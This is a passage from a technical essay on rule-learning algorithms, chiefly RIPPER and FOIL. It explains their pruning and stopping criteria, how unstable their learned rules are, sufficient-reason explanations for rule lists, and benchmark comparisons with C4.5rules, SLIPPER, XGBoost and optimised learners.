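
Here n is the number of conditions that could appear in a rule, k is the number that do, and ||k|| is the number of bits needed to send k. The factor of 0.5 allows for attributes that partly repeat one another.

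For a rule with three conditions out of a possible 50, the fraction q is 0.06. The three chosen conditions take 3 × 4.06 = 12.2 bits and the 47 others take 47 × 0.089 = 4.2, or 16.4 together. Encoding the number 3 takes a few more bits, and halving the sum leaves about 10. With 1,000 possible conditions, the 16.4 would become 29.5, so every rule takes more bits to encode when there are more conditions to choose from.

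Cohen, in *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, the patent on RIPPER, also gives the cost of the errors:

```
if C > T/2:  log2(T+1) + S(C, fp, e/2C) + S(U, fn, fn/U)
otherwise:   log2(T+1) + S(U, fn, e/2U) + S(C, fp, fp/C)
```

The rules cover C examples, fp of which are actually negative, and leave U examples uncovered, fn of which are actually positive. The total number of errors is e. The patent defines T as the number of exceptions, but this must be a mistake, because the formula makes sense only if T is the total number of examples, C + U.

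Suppose there are 1,000 e-mails, of which 100 are spam. With no rules, all 100 are errors, and listing them takes about 509 bits. A rule that covers 30 of them and no legitimate e-mail reduces this to 393 bits. That saves 116 bits, and the rule itself takes only about 10 to encode. Once only 70 spam e-mails remain, a three-condition rule that covers three more saves about 12 bits, slightly more than it takes to encode. If it covers only two, it saves about 8 bits and the total number of bits goes up.

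RIPPER stops adding rules when the description length is more than 64 bits above the smallest value so far, or when no positive examples remain. It tolerates smaller increases because a later rule may bring the total down again. If each useless rule adds 10 bits, RIPPER can add about six before it exceeds the limit. Cohen does not say why he chose 64. After it stops adding rules, RIPPER goes through them from last to first and deletes each one whose removal shortens the description.

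The paper presents this test as a replacement for the 50 per cent test, but the code in Cohen's patent applies both, so a small rule that does badly on a few pruning examples can still end the search early.

Cohen calls IREP with the new score and stopping test IREP*. He found that IREP* had a lower error rate than IREP on 28 of 37 benchmark problems and a higher one on eight. IREP* also learned the artificial concept and a version of Quinlan's chess problem, on which IREP's error had stayed at 0.6 per cent as the number of training positions rose from 100 to 100,000.

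### The optimisation pass

A covering learner chooses its first rule before it has any others, so it cannot account for what the later rules will do. Reduced error pruning avoids this problem because it prunes the complete rule set. RIPPER's last change is a pass over the finished rules, which brings it closer to reduced error pruning.

RIPPER goes through the rules in the order it learned them. For each one, it grows a replacement starting with no conditions, and a revision by adding conditions to the existing rule. It then prunes both, this time choosing the cut that gives the whole rule set the lowest error on the pruning data. To choose between the original, the replacement and the revision, RIPPER puts each into the rule set in turn, deletes any rules that now make the description longer, and keeps the version with the shortest total description. After it has gone through all the rules,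 RIPPER learns new ones for any positive examples that remain uncovered.

Suppose the first rule predicts spam from "remove" alone and a later rule predicts it from "business". RIPPER might revise the first rule by adding the cap on "hp". The narrower rule would miss some spam, but if the "business" rule catches most of what it misses, the whole rule set makes fewer false alarms and improves overall. The first rule then has the cap partly because of the "business" rule, and a reader who studied only the first rule would not see why.

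Cohen found that one such pass lowered the error rate on 28 of the 37 problems and raised it on seven. RIPPER can repeat the pass, and Cohen calls the version with k rounds RIPPERk (this k is not the one in the formula). A second round gave a small further improvement. Two rounds are now typical, according to *Rule Learning by Modularity* (Nössig, Hell and Moser, 2022).

### Several classes and missing values

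Everything so far assumes two classes. When there are more, RIPPER sorts them from the rarest to the most common and learns rules for one class at a time. Suppose a mail system has 200 phishing messages, 1,500 ordinary spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. RIPPER first learns rules that separate phishing from everything else and removes all the messages those rules cover, including any that aren't phishing. It then learns rules that separate spam from legitimate mail in the remaining messages. It learns no rules for legitimate mail, which becomes the default class. The result is a rule list, with the rules for phishing before those for spam.

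Cohen does not say what happens when two classes are equally common. This can matter when there are many small classes, as in the audiology data, which has 226 patients and 24 diagnoses.

When an example has no value for an attribute, every test on that attribute fails. If nobody has measured a patient's insulin, the condition "at least 140" fails and so does "at most 170". Cohen reasons that this pushes the learner towards tests known to succeed on the positive examples. As a result, a patient with many missing measurements also tends to get the default class. The rules would then give the same result for a patient whose insulin is normal and one whose insulin is unknown, though a doctor would want to distinguish them.

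### How much the rules change from run to run

RIPPER splits the data at random before it grows each rule, and different splits can lead to different rules. To account for this, Cohen ran IREP ten times on each problem with a fixed test set and averaged the error rates. This is enough for measuring accuracy, but averaging can't combine ten rule sets into one explanation.

The broadest measurement of this instability is in *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau, Da Veiga and colleagues, 2019), which compared seven rule and tree learners on 19 public datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into ten parts, trained each learner ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and calculated the share of rules that each pair of models had in common. Any two models shared eight ninths of their training data. They had first sorted the values of each numeric attribute into ten bands so that 0.39 and 0.41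 would not count as different thresholds.

RIPPER's average was 0.10 on Spambase, where it learned about 16 rules, so two of its spam filters trained on mostly the same e-mails shared one or two rules on average. Across the 19 datasets, the figure ranged from 0.04 for sonar signals to 0.84 for mushrooms, with a median of 0.32. SIRUS, which the researchers had designed themselves to be stable, came first. RIPPER tied for last place, behind most of the other methods as well.

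RIPPER was most stable on the mushroom, chess endgame, breast cancer and congressional voting datasets, the only four in which every attribute is categorical. Numeric attributes give RIPPER many nearly equivalent thresholds to choose from, so a small change in the data can change which one it picks. However, the stability measure is strict, because it counts two rules that differ in a single condition as completely different.

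Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, found the opposite. They trained RIPPER on two disjoint random halves of the training data and used a similar measure, with values grouped into bands. RIPPER scored a perfect 1.0 on all three datasets, which covered wine quality, forest types and speakers' accents. Margot and Luta warn that they tested few datasets and that the models were not accurate, and suggest that the rules were stable because the models were simple.

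That explanation does not fit their own results. PART, another rule learner, also scored 1.0 on the wine data, although its rules were in total about a hundred times as long as those of the shortest model. Two separate halves of the data probably did not produce the same long rule set, so the measure may have treated different rules as equal. The figures from Bénard and colleagues deserve more weight because they cover more datasets and vary plausibly between them.

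In both studies, the training data changed between runs along with the random split. Training RIPPER repeatedly on identical data and changing only the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, would better isolate the effect of the split. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the resulting rules less arbitrary.

Different rules can still give mostly the same predictions. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), Sushil and colleagues used RIPPER to imitate other classifiers and compared rule sets from different RIPPER settings that scored within 1 per cent of the best one. These rule sets classified 93 to 98 per cent of cases alike. The number of rules they shared varied by class and was lower for classes that were harder to imitate.

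Instability also affects learners that do not work greedily. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) describes a method that builds rule sets by mathematical optimisation. In one example, the method learned from two splits of the COMPAS data on American defendants and produced two rule sets that were almost equally accurate but had no rule in common. Both require a flag called "Score Factor". Among people with that flag, the first rule set predicts that anyone aged 45 or under will reoffend, while the second predicts it for all women and for men aged 25 to 45 with at least ten prior offences. Only the first would therefore predict that a 30-year-old man with the flag and five prior offences will reoffend.

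The defendant might fairly ask why the court uses this rule set and not the other, and the rules don't contain the answer. Instability is an even bigger problem for someone who reads the rules to learn about the world. If "business" appears in a spam rule after one run but not the next, its appearance is weak evidence that the word matters. A condition that recurs over many runs is better evidence.

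### What current programs do differently

Most people who use RIPPER today run a reimplementation. The best known is JRip, which Xin Xu and Eibe Frank wrote for Weka, a machine-learning toolkit from the University of Waikato. According to Weka's *Class JRip*, it scores a pruned rule by (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). This largely solves the problem in the lecture slides, because a rule that covers one positive and no negatives scores 0.67, while a rule that covers 1,000 positives and one negative scores 0.998. During the optimisation pass, JRip instead prunes by overall accuracy, which has the same form as IREP's score. That is reasonable because the pass is meant to reduce the error of the whole rule set.

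JRip keeps both the 64-bit stopping test and the 50 per cent one, though users can switch off the latter. By default it uses a third of the data for pruning, makes two optimisation passes and sets the random seed to 1, so running it twice on the same file gives the same rules. Xu and Frank write that Cohen's original program seems to contain "2 bugs" that slightly affect the size and accuracy of its rule sets, and that JRip avoids them. In their tests the two programs were comparable, with small differences on data like the audiology set, where the order of equally common classes is undefined.

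Other versions depart further from the original. The RIPPER in a Python library from the Technical University of Darmstadt, described on GitHub's *sklearn seco* page, leaves out the optimisation pass and Cohen's way of handling several classes. Its developer says this is why its results differ from JRip's. Such differences may explain some contradictory findings. Nössig and colleagues got much better results for RIPPER on heart disease and diabetes data than another paper had reported, and suggested that the other researchers had used a different implementation or a slightly different version of the data.

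Nössig and colleagues used wittgenstein, a Python package by Ilan Moscovitz. PyPI Stats' *wittgenstein* page listed about 3,800 downloads in thirty days in mid-2026, some possibly automated. The package's default settings match Cohen's on the main points, with a third of the data for pruning, a 64-bit allowance and two optimisation passes. But it handles only one positive class at a time, and it divides each numeric attribute's values into ten ranges before learning.

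These ranges can split what could be one rule into several. In a wine example from the documentation of *wittgenstein* on PyPI, four of the five rules each consist of one condition on proline, one of the measured substances: 736 to 880, 880 to 1,048, 1,048 to 1,227, and over 1,227. Together they cover proline of at least 736, which Cohen's RIPPER could express as one rule with one threshold. A reader of the four rules might wonder what is special about each range. The two-sided limits on blood pressure and insulin in the diabetes rule may likewise come from this procedure rather than from anything about the disease.

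The package also has a "give_reasons" option, which returns the rules behind each prediction. In an example using congressional voting records, one member met the conditions of two rules, and the program listed both. The list is empty for negative predictions because no rule matched.

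## What a learned rule logically says about a prediction

When the wittgenstein package lists the rules behind a positive prediction, each rule on the list is enough by itself to produce that prediction. This is exactly true, not an approximation, because it follows from how the classifier works. It holds even if the rule misclassifies real cases, and no test on data could disprove it.

FOIL's definitions give the same guarantee, although a recursive rule gives only the first step of the reason. In the nine-node network, the second can-reach rule fires for nodes 0 and 8 because node 0 links to node 3 and node 3 can reach node 8. Tracing why node 3 can reach node 8 completes the chain of links from 0 to 3 to 4 to 6 to 8, which proves that the route exists.

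Things get more complicated when rules predict different classes, and when no rule fires at all.

### Conditions that a rule list leaves out

Suppose a mail filter reduces each message to five yes-or-no attributes: whether it contains a link, and whether it contains the words "password", "remove", "business" and "hp". A learner has produced this list:

```
1.  if link and password                     then phishing
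2.  else if remove and business and not hp   then spam
3.  else if remove and hp                    then spam
4.  else                                     legitimate
```

Suppose a message contains "password", "remove" and "business" but has no link and no "hp". Rule 1 fails, rule 2 fires, and the filter predicts spam. The missing link is part of the reason for this prediction, but a reader who looks only at rule 2 would not see that. If the sender adds a link, the message still meets all three of rule 2's conditions ("remove", "business" and no "hp"), but rule 1 fires first and the filter predicts phishing.

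Written out in full, rule 2 applies to messages that contain "remove" and "business", lack "hp", and do not have both a link and "password". Every rule in a list also implicitly requires that no earlier rule predicting a different class matches. Earlier rules for the same class add no such condition. Rule 3, for example, does not require rule 2 to fail, because both predict spam.

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, classify RIPPER's output as an ordered list of rule sets, one per class. RIPPER starts with the rarest class, so the rules for that class have no hidden conditions. A rule for a more common class applies only if no rule for any rarer class matched. In the audiology data, which has 24 diagnoses, the rules for the last diagnosis that gets any apply only when the rules for 22 others have failed to match. A doctor could therefore read a rule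 for the rarest diagnosis on its own, but not a rule for one of the common ones.

Order also helps because a later rule can be shorter if earlier rules have already handled the exceptions. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares lists and unordered sets by the size of the model and of its explanations. Sets did better among models that fit the training data perfectly, and lists did better among sparser models that give up some accuracy to be small. Sparser models are closer to what people want when they ask for a readable model, so a list's hidden conditions may be worth accepting.

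### Predictions with no rule behind them

A second message contains "business" and none of the other four things. No rule fires, so the filter predicts "legitimate" by default, with no rule to explain the prediction. In a two-class model this happens with every prediction of the default class, which is usually the more common one. Most people classified by such a model may therefore get a decision with no stated reason.

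The prediction does have a reason, which is that every rule failed. One can state it by listing one failed condition from each rule. Rule 1 fails without a link, and rules 2 and 3 both fail without "remove", so "no link and no 'remove'" is enough to guarantee the prediction. "No 'password' and no 'remove'" is also enough. The mushroom classifier has eight rules for "poisonous", so at most eight such facts are needed to guarantee "edible".

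Yang and van Leeuwen object that such explanations become complex when there are many rules. A list of features the message lacks also contains no positive evidence that it is legitimate.

### Sufficient reasons

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, work with a definition that makes "enough to guarantee the prediction" precise. It applies to one example v for which the classifier predicts class c:

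A set S of attributes is sufficient if the classifier predicts c for every possible input that has the same values as v on all attributes in S.

S is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient
and no longer is once any attribute is removed.
```

For the first message, the only sufficient reason is that it has no link and contains both "remove" and "business". Unlike rule 2, which fired, this reason includes the absence of a link. It also omits rule 2's condition on "hp", because the same message with "hp" would fail rule 2 but match rule 3, and the filter would still predict spam. A reader has to look below rule 2, at rule 3, to see that the "hp" condition is unnecessary.

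*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) gives an example with six features where the rule that fires has the same two faults. The rule tests features 2, 4 and 6, while the sufficient reason the paper reports consists of features 3, 4 and 6. But the prediction has a second sufficient reason, features 1, 2, 4 and 6, which keeps every condition in the rule and adds one hidden condition. So a condition that is unnecessary in one sufficient reason for a prediction may be necessary in another.

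A fired rule can also be much longer than it needs to be. In one of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's examples, the class is positive if features 1 and 2 are both true or features 3 and 4 are both true. A rule with four conditions fires, although features 3 and 4 alone guarantee a positive class. But the list in this example comes from turning every path of a decision tree into a rule, and a covering learner could express the same function as two rules with two conditions each. The example therefore doesn't show that FOIL or RIPPER often produces rules with unnecessary conditions.

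The definition covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur, so it can make a condition look necessary when in practice it is not. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, address this by adding known constraints. For example, if only people aged 18 or over have a salary, a rule that already requires a salary doesn't need the condition that age is above 10.

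The basic definition of a sufficient reason also fixes exact values. If "remove" makes up 0.5 per cent of the words in an e-mail, the sufficient reason would contain "remove is 0.5", whereas the spam rule has "remove is at least 0.4". The rule is more informative here because it covers a range, although Siala and colleagues note that the definition can be extended to inequalities.

### How hard it is to find them

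Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no efficient algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every rule list unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the list. They also show that unordered rule sets are hard to explain, but an efficient algorithm exists for decision trees.

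One of their proofs, about whether any input at all can receive a given class, is short enough to follow. It starts from satisfiability, a standard hard problem. The problem consists of a set of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Each clause becomes a rule that fires when the clause is false:

```
if not a and not b and c then negative
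```

The default class is positive. An input reaches the default only if it makes every clause true, so a fast way to decide whether any input reaches the default would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. All the rules in this construction predict the same class, as in a two-class RIPPER model, so the difficulty does not come from hidden conditions between classes.

In a two-class model, a reason for predicting the default class is easy to find. It consists of one failed condition from each rule, minus any that the others make redundant. Shortening a rule that fired is harder. A condition can be dropped only if every input that meets the remaining conditions still matches some rule, and different inputs may match different rules.

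People who receive a decision often want to know what would have changed it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that, for a rule list, even deciding whether any change to the input could alter the prediction is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

These are worst-case results, and in practice the computation was fast. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used CN2 to learn 360 rule lists, five from each of 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. They translated each list into a logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. On a laptop, the solver found every sufficient reason for every example in each dataset within the limit of 30 minutes per list. Most examples had only one. The average length of a reason ranged from 1 feature to nearly 16 across datasets.

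Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then measured how much longer than necessary a handmade explanation would be. They assumed a person would write down the conditions of the rule that fired, plus the first failed condition in each earlier rule. A program then removed conditions until every remaining one was needed to guarantee the prediction. On the worst dataset, it removed about half of the conditions on average. This took a small fraction of a second per example.

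That figure probably overstates the problem for RIPPER. Part of the redundancy comes from the procedure, which always takes the first failed condition even when another would rule out several rules. Also, the lists came from CN2 and some were very long, whereas RIPPER prunes its rules heavily. Some unnecessary conditions can still remain after pruning.

### Small models

Hardness results describe what happens as models grow, and a list of five rules is still easy to check. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support for this in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. They show that finding a sufficient reason stays hard even if every rule is short, but is "fixed-parameter tractable" in the number of rules. For any fixed number of rules, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. So having few rules matters more for this purpose than having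 short ones. But the problem remains hard for large collections of small rule sets that vote, even if each set has only a few short rules.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva implicitly concede the point. They left out several recent learners partly because these produce lists of only a couple of rules, too short to be of interest for their experiments.

The reply is effective against the claim that rule lists are impractical to explain. It is less effective against the claim Marques-Silva and Ignatiev actually make, which is that people cannot reliably find the reasons by reading the model. Their argument that it is unrealistic to expect people to solve NP-complete problems is weak, because people solve small cases of such problems, for example when they pack a car. Their examples are more persuasive. The six-feature list has only seven lines, yet it is still easy to give the wrong reason for its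 prediction. For longer lists, it seems sensible to have a solver compute the reason and to show it next to the rule.

This step is sometimes unnecessary. Siala and colleagues show that the features in a fired rule are sufficient if no input can match both that rule and a rule for another class. If the rule set also has no conflicts elsewhere and the rule has no redundant condition, those features form a sufficient reason. Their proof covers only rules that test for exact values. A two-class RIPPER model can't have conflicts because all its rules predict the same class, so only redundant conditions can keep a fired rule's features from forming a sufficient reason.

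Rule sets for several classes do much worse. Siala and colleagues tested rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, that averaged 175 rules. About 50 per cent of the pairs of rules that predicted different classes could fire on the same input. With MLRL-Boomer the figure was 99 per cent, though Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules. High figures are expected, because two rules that have no attributes in common always overlap unless some constraint rules out the combination. Redundant conditions were rare in both tools' rule sets. So in an unordered set with several classes, the main reason not to rely on the fired rule alone is that another rule may contradict it.

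### The least that separates two classes

Removing unnecessary conditions gives a better explanation of the classifier's output but a poorer description of the class. Quinlan's arch example shows how little FOIL needs in order to tell classes apart. The data, from work by Patrick Winston in 1975, contain four structures made of blocks, two of which are arches. The available relations cover the shapes of the blocks, which block supports which, which is to the left of which, and which ones touch. FOIL learned this definition, in which A is the lintel, the block across the top:

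```
arch(A, B, C) <- left-of(B, C), supports(B, A), not touches(B, C)
```

Under the rule FOIL learned, blocks A, B, and C form an arch if B is to the left of C, B supports A, and B and C do not touch. The rule is correct for all four structures in the data, but it would also accept a plank balanced on B while C stands to the right, supporting nothing, and A can be any shape. Quinlan explains that FOIL works from general to specific, so it finds only descriptions that are "minimally sufficient to distinguish" the arches from everything else. FOIL would add more conditions only if the data contained what Winston called near misses, such as a structure that lacks only the second support.

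FOIL and RIPPER learn discriminative rules, which have the form "if the conditions hold, the example belongs to the class." Characteristic rules have the reverse form, "if an example belongs to the class, it has certain properties." For instance, if something is an arch, both its uprights support the lintel. Neither kind of rule implies the other. If mushrooms with a foul odour are poisonous, it doesn't follow that all poisonous mushrooms have one, and someone who drew that conclusion might eat a poisonous mushroom that doesn't smell bad.

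A discriminative rule also depends on what the class is being separated from, and several very different rules may separate the two equally well. Quinlan used Michalski's puzzle of ten drawings of trains, five heading east and five heading west. FOIL learned that a train is eastbound if it has a short car with a closed top. For the westbound trains, Michalski's program INDUCE found that each has either three cars, counting the engine, or a car with a jagged top. FOIL's rule for them requires a long, closed car with two wheels. All of these rules fit the trains they cover, but none explains why a train would head east or west.

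### When rule sets conflict or no rule fires

FOIL's westbound rule covers only three of the five westbound trains, because the encoding limit did not allow another rule. The other two match neither the eastbound nor the westbound definition. Separate rule sets for each class can therefore leave an example without a class, or assign it to two.

When rules for different classes fire on the same example, Nössig and colleagues use the longest one's prediction. That rule holds for the example, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction by itself. The full reason is that this rule fired and none of the longer rules for other classes did. Rule lists have a similar hidden condition, since a rule in a list decides the prediction only if no earlier rule fired.

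Length is also a questionable way to choose between rules. A long rule is more specific, which is a reason to prefer it, but a rule can be long because it has fitted accidents in the training data. Nössig and colleagues plan to replace length with a measure of confidence, so that a rule that was right on 90 of the 100 training examples it covered would score 0.9. This would be a better way to choose, but rules would still override each other in an order that their conditions do not show.

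When no rule fires, Nössig and colleagues choose the class whose rule has the highest share of its conditions met, which gives even less of a reason for the prediction. One of their rules for recognising a handwritten zero tests eight pixels, so an image that passes six of the tests scores 75 per cent. If the best rule for the digit six has seven conditions and the image meets five, or 71 per cent, the program predicts zero. If one more pixel were black, so that the image met six of the seven conditions, the rule for six would score 86 per cent and the program would predict six, even though the image would match the rule for zero just as well as before.

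Meeting six of the eight conditions for a zero is therefore not a sufficient reason to predict a zero. A sufficient reason would have to guarantee that no rule for any other digit scores higher. The partial match shows only a resemblance, but it is still somewhat useful because the reader can see exactly which conditions failed. Nössig and colleagues call such predictions "partially justified". Their voting method requires an image to meet at least 70 per cent of a rule's conditions, since one that met only half could show almost any digit.

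Judging a case by how closely it resembles a rule is reasonable for handwriting, where a stroke may miss a pixel by accident. It is harder to defend for the diabetes rule, which has only two conditions, one on blood pressure and one on insulin. A patient who meets only one of them scores 50 per cent, whichever one it is.

### Rule sets designed to need no order

Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most rule sets described as unordered have a hidden order, because some ranking decides which rule applies when two conflict. This ranking is harder to trace than the order of a rule list, since a reader can see neither the ranking nor which rules overlap. They first proposed an alternative in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022). Each rule in their model, TURS, gives a probability for each class, and no rule overrules another.

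Their example is about flight delays:

```
if winter and snow                             then P(delayed) = 0.72
if departure 17:00-21:00 and large hub         then P(delayed) = 0.35
if previous flight late and turnaround < 40 min then P(delayed) = 0.68
else                                           P(delayed) = 0.15
```

A flight leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in snow, so it matches the first two rules. In a rule list, only the first rule would be used, and the second would apply only to flights that do not leave in winter snow. TURS instead uses the share of delays among all training flights that match at least one of the two rules. Suppose 100 training flights matched the snow rule, 300 matched the evening rule and none matched both. Then 72 of the first group and 105 of the second were delayed, or 177 out of 400, so the model predicts a 44 per cent chance of delay.

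This keeps the rules free of hidden conditions. The 0.35 is the share of delays among all evening flights from large hubs, including snowy ones, and it stays the same whatever other rules the set contains. But the model puts the December flight's risk well below 72 per cent, which is odd because most travellers would expect snow during the evening rush to be at least as bad as snow alone. The model uses only the fact that the flight meets at least one of the two conditions, even though it meets both.

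Yang and van Leeuwen considered using only the flights that match both rules, but rejected this because there are often too few for a reliable estimate and because the overlap would become a separate region that neither rule describes. They defend the "or" by proving that when overlapping rules give different probabilities, the model fits worse than one that treats the overlap separately. The learning procedure favours models that fit well, so it tends to choose rules that agree where they overlap. If two rules give 0.70 and 0.72, either one is a nearly correct explanation of a prediction of 0.71. The learner should avoid conflicts like the one in the flight example, 0.72 against 0.35, but it isn't guaranteed to.

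TURS still needs a default. A flight that matches none of the three rules gets a 15 per cent chance of delay, and the only reason for that figure is that the flight was not in winter snow, did not leave a large hub in the evening, and did not follow a late arrival with a short turnaround.

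## Benchmark tests of accuracy and rule-set size

A rule can guarantee what a classifier predicts, but that prediction may still be wrong. Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared collections of labelled data, to measure how often FOIL and RIPPER are right and how many rules they need. They train each program on part of a dataset and count its errors on the rest.

### RIPPER against C4.5rules

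Cohen compared RIPPER mainly with C4.5rules, a companion program to C4.5. C4.5rules grows a large decision tree, rewrites its paths as rules and then searches for a subset of them with a short description length. The 37 classification problems in the comparison had 57 to 5,000 training examples and 2 to 24 classes, and covered subjects such as DNA sequences, congressional votes, forest fires and failing equipment.

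For problems that came with a test set, Cohen ran C4.5rules once and averaged ten runs of the randomised learners. For the others, Cohen used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. He repeated this ten times with different splits.

| Learner | Won-lost-tied against C4.5rules | Average error ratio | Ratio without mushroom data |
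|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL on attribute tables, no pruning | 17-20-0 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| IREP | 11-23-3 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| IREP* | 16-21-0 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER | 20-15-2 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER2 | 21-15-1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The error ratio is the learner's error rate divided by that of C4.5rules, so a ratio below 1 means the learner was more accurate. Ratios become extreme when errors are rare. On the mushroom data, C4.5rules had an error rate of 0.2 per cent and IREP 3.1 per cent, and this one dataset raised IREP's average ratio from 1.13 to 1.51. RIPPER made no errors on this dataset, which is why its average falls below 1 when the dataset is included.

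IREP's pruning had not improved accuracy. FOIL without pruning, which simply fits the training data, won more problems than IREP. Excluding the mushroom problem, IREP's error rates averaged 13 per cent higher than those of C4.5rules. The new pruning score and stopping test reduced the gap to 6 per cent, and the optimisation pass reduced it to 1 per cent. A second optimisation pass eliminated the gap.

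Cohen's abstract reports that RIPPER's error was lower than or equal to that of C4.5rules on 22 of the 37 problems. RIPPER2 won 21 of these and tied one, and C4.5rules won the other 15. Two equally good programs would produce a split at least this uneven on the 36 untied problems about 40 per cent of the time. Cohen accordingly wrote that RIPPER2 was not significantly better. The average difference in error was a tenth of a percentage point, so the two programs were about equally accurate on these problems.

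The 37 problems are also not all independent, so they provide less evidence than 37 separate problems would. Ten are variants of one text-sorting task, five come from one table of 106 bridges, and five more come from two other families. When Cohen counted each family as one problem and left out the mushroom data, the ratio was 1.005, which is still a draw.

RIPPER2's error rates were about 5 per cent higher than those of C4.5rules on problems with at most 150 examples, and about 6 per cent lower on larger problems. Holding back data for pruning probably hurts accuracy most when there is little data.

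### When rules vote

Cohen had improved RIPPER while testing it on these same problems, so the changes might have suited them by luck. Cohen and Singer (1999) guarded against this in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* by developing a new learner, SLIPPER, on sixteen two-class problems and then testing it on sixteen others. Most of the second sixteen had not been used to develop RIPPER either, so they are also a fairer test of RIPPER. RIPPER and C4.5rules each had the lower error on eight of them.

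SLIPPER builds single rules much as RIPPER does. Instead of removing the examples a rule covers, it keeps them and changes their weights, lowering the weight of covered examples that the rule gets right and raising the weight of those it gets wrong. This is a form of boosting, a general method for combining many weak classifiers. Each rule also receives a confidence:

```
confidence  =  0.5 × ln( W+ / W- )
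```

W+ and W- are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that the rule covers. A small constant added to both prevents division by zero. To classify an example, SLIPPER adds up the confidences of the rules that cover it and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. The default rule covers every example and is the only rule with a negative confidence.

SLIPPER had a lower error rate than RIPPER on 20 of the 32 problems, a higher one on 9 and the same on 3. Its error rates were about 4 per cent lower on average. This is decent evidence that SLIPPER is more accurate, though it falls just short of the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

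RIPPER's rule sets were much smaller, with an average of 6.0 rules against 17.8 for SLIPPER, 22.1 for C4.5rules and 30.7 for C4.5rules' commercial successor. This is the best benchmark result for RIPPER as a source of explanations, because it matched the accuracy of C4.5rules with about a quarter as many rules.

Each SLIPPER rule is as readable as a RIPPER rule, but it doesn't explain a prediction in the same way, because SLIPPER adds up the confidences of all the rules that match. Suppose positives make up 70 per cent of the weight covered by a rule on "remove" and also by a rule on "business". Each rule then has a confidence of 0.42. If the default rule has a confidence of -0.5, an e-mail that matches only the "remove" rule scores -0.08 and counts as legitimate, while one that matches both scores 0.34 and counts as spam. In a RIPPER rule set, either rule alone would classify the e-mail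 as spam.

With SLIPPER, the reason for a prediction is a combination of rules, and a reader has to add up their confidences to find it. The confidences are also hard to interpret individually. SLIPPER calculates them from examples it has already reweighted, so 0.42 doesn't mean that the rule is right about 70 per cent of real e-mails. But a reader can see that one piece of evidence counts for more than another, and can ignore every rule that does not fire. Cohen and Singer designed SLIPPER so that readers could ignore those rules, which earlier systems for boosting rules did not allow.

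### Against boosted trees and neural networks

Nössig and colleagues compared FOIL and RIPPER with stronger but less readable models. For most datasets they used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For the two image collections they used a seven-layer neural network. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases classified correctly, with each rule learner working alone.

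| Data | FOIL | RIPPER | Decision tree | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 80.7 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| Heart disease | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Diabetes | 74.7 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| COVID-19 blood tests | 83.1 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| MNIST digits | 91.7 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Dental bills | 78.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

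On tabular data, RIPPER is about five to eight percentage points less accurate than the stronger model. It misclassifies about 94 of every 1,000 e-mails, roughly twice as many as XGBoost, which misclassifies about 46. On handwritten digits, RIPPER makes eight times as many errors as the neural network, probably because its rules test whether individual pixels are black or white.

The small gap on the clothing images is misleading because Nössig and colleagues did not try to build the best possible network. They cite a published result of 96.9 per cent on the same images.

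The dental bills come from the German insurer Allianz, which provided about half a million training examples. The task is to identify the type of service on each line of a bill. A few types are very common, so accuracy understates the difference between RIPPER and XGBoost. On average, RIPPER found 59 per cent of the cases of each type, and XGBoost found 75 per cent.

Small datasets give unreliable accuracy figures. The heart disease data cover 303 patients, so a test set of one fifth has about 61. On one split FOIL scored 86.9 per cent and RIPPER 85.3, about 13 points above their averages over ten splits, so reporting only that split would overstate the accuracy of both. Nössig and colleagues cite a newer rule learner, FOLD-SE, as scoring about 75 per cent on the heart and diabetes data. That is close to RIPPER's average on the heart data and well below it on the diabetes data, but the results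 are hard to compare because the FOLD-SE figure comes from the paper that also reported much worse results for RIPPER.

### Optimised rule learners

FOIL and RIPPER search greedily, so a more thorough search might find better rules. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total of training errors plus a penalty for each rule, and it can rule out whole groups of lists without checking each one. CLASSY chooses rule lists by description length, the same principle that RIPPER uses to decide when to stop.

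*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (November 2026) compares differentiable rule learners with RIPPER and with black-box models on 42 tabular datasets of 500 to 67,557 rows. Every method had the same budget for tuning its settings. The results are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

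| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| CORELS (finished 34 of 42 datasets) | 65.9 |
| RIPPER | 66.6 |
| CLASSY | 68.6 |
| Single decision tree | 73.5 |
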